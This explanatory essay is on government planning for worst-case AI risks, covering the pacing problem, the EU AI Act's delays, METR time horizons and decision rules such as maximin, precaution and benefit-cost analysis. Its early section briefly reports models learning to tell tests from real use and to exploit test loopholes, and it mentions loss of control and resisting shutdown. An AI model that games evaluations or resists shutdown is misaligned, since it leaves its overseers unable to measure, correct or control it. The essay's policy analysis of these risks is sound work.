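# Planning for worst-case AI risks when policy lags behind the technology

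## Why governments must plan for AI harms that have not yet happened

Planning for worst-case AI risks is the part of AI policy that deals with plausible harms that have not yet occurred. Two frequently discussed examples are an AI system that helps an untrained person build a biological weapon and AI systems that escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. The concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers, whereas older systems did one fixed job. Governments can use records of past floods and epidemics to plan for new ones, but they have no such records for the gravest AI harms, and the technology changes while officials are still studying last year's models.

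A ministry that waits for proof of harm before acting is choosing to keep the existing rules, and it will be accountable for the result if those rules turn out not to cover the harm.

### Why rules arrive late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and agencies that govern it, as he explained to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). In his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, Larry Downes makes the stronger claim that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes this claim with approval. The gap does not always matter. For example, a fraud statute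 written before computers existed can still cover fraud committed with a chatbot. The gap matters when existing rules don't cover a new harm, or when they still apply to something they no longer fit.

Passing laws faster would not fully solve the problem, because governments would still not know early on which laws to pass. In 1980 David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily steer a technology when it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

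The second half of this trap is unusually severe for AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model afterwards, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than if it ran only on the company's own servers. Regulators therefore lose the option of a recall on the day of release, whereas in most industries their options shrink over years.

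The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts helped write the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

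Evidence about AI risks comes slowly, partly for reasons specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use or what damage it can do. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. And developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. They acted on thin evidence, and it is still hard to say how much harm the safeguards prevented, because nobody knows how many novices would have failed anyway for lack of materials or laboratory skill.

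Some AI harms are already well documented, including scams that use AI-generated content and attacks in which criminals use AI to find and exploit software flaws. For harms that depend on future abilities, such as loss of control, the report had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. According to the report, which used evidence published before December 2025, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas.

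### Two calendars

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, shows how policy can lag behind the technology. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and it entered into force that August. Most of its provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026.

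In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before some of the rules they postponed were due to apply (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

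METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tracks their progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months.

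| Date | EU AI Act | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | A few seconds at most for GPT-2, a model from 2019 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | – |
| March 2025 | First prohibitions already apply | About 50 minutes |
| November–December 2025 | Commission proposes amendments | About 4 hours 49 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| July 2026 | Postponement takes effect | – |
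| November 2026 | – | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |
| December 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in products | Unknown |

The postponement for stand-alone systems lasts sixteen months. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about twentyfold in that time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, though. The amendments give industry and regulators time to put technical standards and support in place before enforcement begins, and enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to show compliance also causes problems. The duties on general-purpose models, which come closest to addressing the worst-case risks, have applied since August 2025. The EU also has a statute, while the several proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress put forward in 2026 have not become law.

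### What the time horizon measures

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model on the tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs, h the model's horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. It does not give the time a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

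METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This seems to affect the early part of the trend more than the latest part, since leading models are already past the easier range.

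It is much less certain how well the number applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can grade them. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, and adds that some work is not worth automating below a 98% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares a frontier estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success with OpenAI's records of its own research work. He finds the estimate 133 times too high, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was converted from a different index rather than measured by METR, so the conversion may account for some of that gap. Still, METR's own caveats give reason to expect a large gap between tidy tests and messy work.

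The more serious limit for governments is that a time horizon does not measure harm. They cannot tell from a 27-hour horizon on software tasks whether a model could resist being shut down or help someone make a pathogen. Measurement has also lagged behind the technology. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length.

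### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Late rules would matter less if officials could estimate the probability of the harms they fear, and sometimes they can. In the technical sense, risk is a situation in which people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A car insurer cannot tell which customers will crash this year, but it knows roughly how many will because it has data from millions of past policies. Similarly, a bank that has tested an AI fraud filter on many past payments can estimate what share of honest customers the filter will block, as long as future payments resemble the past ones.

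Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for estimating their odds. For example, someone who sues a neighbour on a point that no court has ever ruled on will win, lose or settle, but there are no similar cases from which to calculate the chance of each. The same uncertainty applies to whether a given AI model gives a novice decisive help with biological weapons. In 2025, the developers could not say how likely this was.

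Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. A teenager who picks a trade today may work into the 2070s, so some of the jobs they are choosing among do not exist yet. The effects of AI systems speeding up AI research are uncertain in the same way. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and there is no agreed list of what a dramatic acceleration would bring.

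The line between risk and Knightian uncertainty is disputed. Some decision theorists hold that a person can always assign a probability to a belief, for instance by asking which bets she would take, and on that view Knightian uncertainty is only risk with poor data. Uncertainty can also become risk as data accumulate. The crash rate of a new kind of car, for example, is unknown at first but becomes measurable as the cars are driven more. No one can safely gather such data on an unprecedented catastrophe, because the first data point would be the catastrophe.

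### Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

A forecast gives a date or a probability that people can later check against events. The original METR study extrapolated its trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and projected that it would reach a month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in the second half of 2027. Longer-range forecasts can be more fragile. According to METR's note, changing a single parameter on which little data exists moves one well-known model's date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

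A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans. It need not be likely or bad. Bengio and colleagues present forecasts alongside four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The UK government has also published its own scenarios.

A worst-case scenario is the most harmful outcome that people judge plausible under a given policy, even if no one can say how likely it is. The worst case therefore depends on the policy. With no rules, it might be a released model that helps someone start an epidemic, while under a strict ban, it might be development moving to a country with no safeguards. Much of the argument about worst cases is about which outcomes count as plausible.

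### Five ways to decide

Some people would choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and would not let a lack of proof delay protection. Others would choose the policy with the best expected result, weighting the value of each outcome by the best available estimate of its probability, however rough. Critics of early regulation would wait for evidence of harm and meanwhile strengthen society's ability to absorb and recover from damage, whatever its cause. Analysts who distrust any single set of probabilities would test policies across many possible futures and choose those that do acceptably in most of them. Finally, a government can prepare crisis responses in advance and decide now which measures will take effect if events cross a stated threshold.

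These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. If nobody can, calculations of expected harm have little basis. The second is whether waiting for evidence is worse than acting early, which depends on how quickly harm would spread and how hard a bad law is to repeal. The third is whether worst-case scenarios improve decisions by exposing gaps in a plan or distort them by making a vivid story seem probable.

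## Avoid the worst outcome: precaution and the maximin rule

People who want governments to guard against the worst outcome draw on two ideas that are easily confused. The precautionary principle concerns how much proof a government needs before it acts. Maximin is a rule for choosing among policies when nobody knows what will happen. A person can accept some form of the precautionary principle and still reject maximin.

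### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that require very different things. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental harm. They can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

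The usual source for the strong form is a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the 1998 Wingspread conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces it. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without full proof of cause and effect, and said that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The threat no longer has to be serious or irreversible, or the measures cost-effective.

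For AI, the two forms lead to very different laws. Under the weak form, a ministry could not reject a rule requiring developers to report dangerous test results merely because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Under the strong form, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer could do so, because pre-release tests differ from real use, so the strong form might amount to a ban.

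The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak form unobjectionable. Some critics call it empty, because a government can accept it and never take any precautions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the weak form restricts which decision methods a government may use. Some methods, including standard cost–benefit analysis, need numerical probabilities, and if officials do nothing because nobody has those numbers, they violate the weak form. Governments have also violated it in practice. They often disregarded warnings about asbestos because there was no proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many people.

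### Maximin and minimax regret

To apply maximin, an official writes down the worst outcome of each policy and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If w(c, s) stands for how well policy c turns out in future s, maximin picks the policy with the largest value of

min over s of w(c, s)

Minimax regret looks at missed opportunities as well. The regret of a policy in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which means the smallest value of

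max over s of [ (max over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s) ]

where d runs over all the available policies. Neither rule uses probabilities. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, whereas minimax regret needs actual amounts, because it subtracts one from another.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can leave a new kind of AI alone, license it or ban it, and the AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous.

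| Policy | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Licensing | +70 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The ban is best under maximin because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −60 for licensing and −1,000 for no rule. If the AI is safe, having no rule is best, so the regret is 30 for licensing and 100 for the ban. If the AI is dangerous, the ban is best, and the regret is 60 for licensing and 1,000 for no rule. Licensing is therefore best under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 60, compared with 100 for the ban and 1,000 for no rule. Both answers stay the same whether the chance of danger is one in a million or nine in ten.

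Minimax regret has the awkward feature that removing an unchosen option can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose we change the table so that licensing loses 80 instead of 60 if the AI is dangerous. Licensing is still the choice, because its largest regret is 80 and the ban's is 100. Now suppose parliament rules out having no rule. The best possible result with safe AI is then licensing's 70, so the ban's largest regret falls to 70, below licensing's 80, and the ban becomes the choice. This breaks a consistency condition that Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes as perhaps the most central in the theory of choice.

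Maximin can also favour doing nothing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, and will in any case harm animals that drink the water. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst case of treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17, while the worst case of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours adding the iron, because the largest possible regret is 5 from adding it and 7 from doing nothing. Hansson thinks that maximin gives the properly precautionary answer here. Other writers prefer minimax regret as a reading of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

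### When the rule makes sense

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, argues that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to leave people worse off. A regulator who looks only at worst cases will give up a large gain to avoid a slightly larger loss. In one of his examples, allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities, and a regulator following maximin would ban it.

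He nevertheless lists four situations in which the rule is attractive. In the first, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the second, they are highly improbable but so bad that avoiding them is still worthwhile on average. The third is Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. In the fourth, the probabilities have "fat tails", as they do for earthquake losses. Extreme outcomes are then more likely than under a bell curve, which roughly describes adult heights.

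Under the first two of these conditions, an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would already favor eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds nothing. It can change the decision only under uncertainty and perhaps fat tails. On fat tails, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build artificial general intelligence, draws on results by the economist Martin Weitzman and others. They found that deep uncertainty about catastrophe warrants aggressive precaution because the standard calculation of expected benefit breaks down. Even in these cases, Sunstein sees a difficulty when eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

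Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replaces the list with two questions that a regulator can often answer without probabilities: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and what would society lose by avoiding it? In the example of the $2 billion technology, the worst case is tolerable and the loss from a ban is large, so he would reject maximin. He would accept maximin if the worst case were mass death and the technology were only slightly more useful than its substitutes.

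He also points out that precautions compete for money. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and another thousand harms that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it would spend on the catastrophes first and might run out of money after dealing with one. A government that treats AI as its only worst case avoids this problem by ignoring pandemics and nuclear war.

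Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which she cannot do under Knightian uncertainty. But he grants that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can often put the chance of a catastrophe within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and if they know that the whole range is tiny, the objection regains some of its force.

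The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule borrowed from John Rawls, who used maximin to argue about justice and set strict limits on when it applies. In a 2006 essay, Gardiner says that precaution should follow maximin when four conditions are all met: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. He illustrates this with a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second because the extra $50 matters so little.

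Gardiner's rule is hard to apply to AI mainly because of its condition about gains. A government that bans a whole class of AI gives up medicines, income and safety improvements that people care about a great deal, so the rule would not support the ban. It fits narrower measures better. If a developer has to make its models refuse detailed help with turning a pathogen into a weapon, almost nobody loses anything they value, and the requirement guards against an unacceptable outcome.

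Gardiner's own examples show how easily people misjudge whether the conditions hold. He thought that genetically modified crops met them as well as climate change did, but Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a more basic doubt in reply to Gardiner, arguing that careful people use many different precautionary practices and that no single rule captures what they have in common.

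### Tokson's case for maximin in AI policy

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) makes the most direct argument that governments should apply maximin to AI now. It responds to the publication AI Snake Oil, in which computer scientists argued that catastrophic AI risk is too uncertain to justify restricting what people do. Tokson replies that governments have acted on pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. When a technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, he says, policymakers should choose the approach with the least bad worst outcome, which for AI means regulating instead of waiting. As a small first step, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill thirteen days after the article appeared.

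The argument is a good one against doing nothing, but it does not show that maximin supports SB 1047. In the invented table, licensing has a better worst case than no rule (−60 against −1,000), but a ban has a better worst case than licensing, so maximin ranks the ban higher. Tokson reaches a moderate policy because he compares regulation only with its absence and does not consider a ban. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but it requires weighing benefits against harms, which maximin does not do.

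He also argues that people can roughly estimate the chance of extinction from AI by estimating the probability of each step towards it and multiplying. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The value of such estimates is disputed, but if they are even roughly right, the risk meets Sunstein's condition of a worst case that is very bad and not improbable, and a government can justify strong regulation without maximin.

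### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

They first argue that precaution now extends beyond environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, and a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and plant and animal health lets members adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. From this they infer that precaution is a general principle of international law, which would cover AI too.

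To argue that states must take precautions, and not merely that they may, Druzin and colleagues rely on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the tribunal tied precaution to the due diligence that states owe. States must take appropriate measures even when the evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A 2024 opinion on greenhouse gases and the sea confirmed the link. Human rights law then defines what the duty requires, because under the right to life states must protect people from threats to their lives as well as refrain from killing them. When small island states pressed for climate action in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators that his people could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues compare AI's critics with these states.

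The weakest part of the argument is the claim that precaution is a general principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge contrary authority in their notes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it applied only to the environment in general international law. The tribunal's later opinions strengthen the principle, but both concern the sea, so they do not refute Trouwborst's point.

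Even if the argument is right, the duty is mild compared with maximin. Due diligence requires appropriate measures, and a state that licensed frontier AI and inspected its developers could plausibly claim to have taken them, which would be harder for a state that did nothing.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution, which he aims at the strong form of the principle in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that it forbids everything. A regulator who demands long trials for a new medicine protects patients from a bad drug but may let others die waiting for a good one. A country that bans nuclear power out of caution will probably burn more coal. Costly rules can also harm health by making people poorer, and estimates at the time put this at one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, but on the lowest of them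 a $200 million safety rule could cause almost 30 deaths. If the principle prohibits any step that carries a risk, it prohibits both adopting such a rule and going without it.

AI regulation has worst cases too. Besides pushing development abroad, a ban could delay a treatment for a common disease.

Defenders of precaution reply that few people hold the principle Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall says that the paralysis depends on assuming that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and in the historical cases that defenders cite, the harms from regulating and from not regulating were usually far from equal. Randall accepts that a precaution should not leave people facing a greater threat overall.

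Maximin avoids the objection in a different way, because it compares worst cases and does not prohibit every option that has one. Suppose that in the invented table a ban would push development abroad, so that the result if the AI is dangerous is −200 instead of 0. Maximin now picks licensing. It still gives an answer, but that answer depends on how well the official predicts the effects of a ban. Sunstein suspects that officials often skip this prediction, because a vivid danger can make people neglect both its probability and the side effects of the precaution.

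A more technical version of the objection is harder to answer. The philosopher Martin Peterson and, following him, Stewart have tried to write the principle as an exact rule. One version rejects whichever of two options is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and allows either if they are equally likely to. If two licensing schemes carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to lead to a costly but survivable accident, the rule allows either scheme, although any sensible person would choose the one less likely to cause the accident. The rule therefore contradicts the idea that, other things being equal, a smaller chance of a bad outcome is better. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains even when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values involved.

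Letting lesser harms break the tie is an obvious repair, and he allows that a defender might want this. But he also proves an inconsistency for a version without the clause that causes the problem. Some philosophers conclude that precaution should remain a general principle that governments turn into rules for specific dangers, as they do with other broad legal duties.

### The gains that maximin leaves out

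The other main objection is that maximin ignores very large benefits. Suppose that safe AI is a hundred times as valuable as the invented table assumes, worth 10,000 with no rule and 7,000 under licensing. Maximin still picks the ban, because no option's worst case has changed. Minimax regret instead picks no rule, despite the possible loss of 1,000, because the largest regret is now 1,000 for no rule, 3,000 for licensing and 10,000 for the ban.

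Sunstein calls AI's greatest potential benefits "miracles" and regards them as the counterpart of worst cases. If it is reasonable to worry about a catastrophe of unknown probability, it seems arbitrary to ignore a cure for cancer whose probability is also unknown. He thinks a government that eliminated AI's worst cases would lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

One reply, which Gardiner gives, is to accept the point and use maximin only where little is lost. Sunstein worries that this makes the rule trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose nothing by doing so. That seems a little harsh, because governments sometimes fail to take precautions even when they would lose little. But the rule then gives no help with precautions that require a large sacrifice, and most of the argument over frontier AI is about those.

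The economist Jonathan Aldred goes further, arguing that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Human extinction is the obvious candidate, since the people who would have enjoyed the gains would be dead. The argument is weaker for a disaster that society could survive. It could also justify almost any sacrifice if a government applied it to every conceivable route to extinction, which is why Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic is important. A ban that a later government can lift gives up less than the table suggests, because it keeps open the choice of releasing the technology once people know more. Economists call this benefit option value.

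Sunstein is attracted to a compromise between maximising the average and putting the worst-off first. In experiments on how people divide goods, most participants chose a rule for society that maximised the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could do the same with AI by ruling out any policy whose worst case falls below some floor and choosing among the rest on ordinary grounds. In the original table, a floor of −100 rules out having no rule and leaves licensing and the ban. The drawback is that somebody has to set the floor, and a floor of −50 would rule out licensing as well.

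### Precaution against futures nobody has listed

All these rules require a list of possible futures, which nobody can draw up with confidence under deep uncertainty. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose a way to take precautions against futures missing from the list.

They give each listed future a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities, then do the same for an added residual state, which stands for "none of the above". Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so raising one does not force the others down.

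Dominitz and Manski set three tests for whether a decision rule can use such weights. The rule should never rank an option above another that does at least as well in every possible future and better in some. It should ignore futures with zero membership. And if it selects the option that is best in a given future, giving that future more weight should not change the selection. Minimax regret passes all three tests when regrets are multiplied by the weights. Maximin can fail the last two. When every payoff is positive, for instance, multiplying payoffs by the weights gives an impossible future a score of zero, so maximin treats it as the worst case. Giving a future more weight also raises its score, so maximin is less likely to treat it as the worst case.

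No one knows how well any policy would do in the residual state, so they put limits on it instead. Let μ be the membership of the residual state, and suppose that a safe option would do better there than a permissive one by at least L and at most U, where L is not negative. If the permissive option wins on the listed futures, weighted minimax regret switches to the safe option when

μ × U ≥ the safe option's largest weighted regret in the listed futures

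We can apply this method to licensing and the ban from the original table, leaving out the "no rule" option and giving both listed futures full membership. Licensing wins at first because its largest regret is 60, while the ban's is 70. Now suppose that in an unforeseen future with membership μ, the ban would do better than licensing by between 50 and 500. The ban overtakes licensing once μ × 500 passes 70, at a membership of 0.14.

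Dominitz and Manski also extend the rule of adding up weighted payoffs. Under that rule, licensing leads by 10 on the listed futures. It stays ahead if μ is below 0.02, and the ban is better if μ is above 0.2. Between those values the rule gives no ranking, because which option is better depends on how bad the surprise is.

The result depends heavily on L not being negative, which means that surprises never favour the permissive option. This part builds on the work of the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who justify precaution by supposing that surprises are mostly unpleasant and come mainly from the option people understand less well. That is plausible when comparing a new kind of AI with carrying on without it, but less so if a ban would itself have unforeseen effects, such as secret development by a hostile state. If the ban could do worse than licensing by as much as it could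 do better, the residual state no longer favours either.

Under this method, an official who cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe must instead choose μ, L and U, which are also hard to set. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to assign a membership to a future they cannot describe, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can do it.

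## Weigh expected costs and benefits, however rough the numbers

People who favour expected-value reasoning think that an official who has to guess at μ, L and U should simply guess the probability of danger. They pick the policy with the highest probability-weighted net benefit, and they accept rough numbers because the decision often stays the same across a wide range of them.

### Break-even probabilities

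Let p be the probability that the new AI in the invented table is dangerous. The expected values are

No rule: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Licensing: 70(1 − p) − 60p = 70 − 130p

Ban: 0

Having no rule is best when p is below about 3.1%, licensing is best from there to about 53.8%, and the ban is best above that. No rule and licensing are equally good at the first threshold, where 100 − 1,100p = 70 − 130p. Licensing and the ban are equally good at the second, where 130p = 70.

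A policymaker need only judge which of these bands p falls in. Two advisers who put the danger at 5% and 40% disagree by a factor of eight, but both should recommend licensing. Advisers who put it at 2% and 4% should recommend different policies, though a mistake near the boundary does relatively little harm. At 4%, having no rule is worth 56 on average and licensing about 65, compared with −340 and 18 at 40%.

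The bands depend on the payoffs. If a ban would push development abroad and lead to a loss of 200 when the AI is dangerous, licensing beats the ban at every probability. If safe AI is a hundred times as valuable as the table assumes, having no rule is best until p reaches 76%.

How well licensing works matters at least as much as p. In the table, we assume that licensing cuts the loss from 1,000 to 60. If it cut the loss only to 500, licensing would be best only if p were between 5.7% and 12.3%, and our two advisers would no longer agree. Officials can study how well an inspection regime works more easily than the chance of a catastrophe, so they may do better to focus on that.

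### Circular A-4 and the case in words

US agencies already do this kind of analysis for ordinary regulations, following Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In a benefit-cost analysis, an agency estimates all the effects of a proposed rule, in money where it can, and the rule passes only if the benefits exceed the costs.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed amending the circular to cover catastrophic risks, which he defines as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Agencies would do a benefit-cost analysis and write a detailed argument for the policy that does not rest on the numbers alone. He found no public federal assessment that tried to value pandemic mitigation or the regulation of misaligned AI. He prefers this approach to the precautionary principle partly because benefit-cost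 analysis is entrenched in Washington, and partly because he thinks officials act on implicit probabilities whether they state them or not. The circular covers only formal rulemaking, so he also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

The written argument is meant to guard against what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a research programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would be worth $60 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so that is equivalent to saving 6,000 people. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of extinction, so people could justify almost any programme by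 claiming that it achieves one.

Phillips-Robins replies that officials should trust an estimate less when it is both very large and very uncertain. In some statistical models, this adjustment is so large that a policy's expected value falls as its claimed payoff rises. A written argument also gives Congress and outside experts something to check. It is less clear what an agency should do when its numbers support one policy and its written argument supports another.

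OMB's April 2023 draft revision of the circular expanded the guidance on several subjects, including the treatment of uncertainty (Hay and Xie, 2023). OMB issued the final version that November. In 2025 an executive order told OMB's director to revoke it and restore the September 2003 version (White House, 2025), and OMB did so that February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thought research on regulation had developed enough by then to justify a substantial update.

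US agencies therefore now work from guidance that is 23 years old, though it still allows rough numbers. When an agency cannot quantify an important benefit, the 2003 circular recommends a break-even analysis, which estimates how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Benefit-cost analysis is harder when the rarest outcomes account for most of the expected harm, as they can when probabilities have fat tails. Phillips-Robins uses the stock market to show how far fat-tailed distributions differ from a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500's largest monthly gain was 50.3% and its largest monthly loss was 26.4%. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest gain over those 150 years would have been about 16% and the largest loss about 15%.

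In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that fat tails can make the standard calculation break down. He reasoned that most observations come from ordinary conditions, so an analyst can learn little from them about extremes. She has to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and once she allows for the chance that her estimate is too low, extreme outcomes become more likely in her forecast, which fattens its tail.

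Weitzman then assumes, as economists commonly do, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. In the usual formulas, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability, and this sum may be infinite.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a loss of 1, and each worse disaster is ten times as large as the last. If each is also a tenth as likely, every disaster adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each is a twentieth as likely, the disasters add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.2. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns cases like the first, where the expected loss is infinite and society should apparently give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

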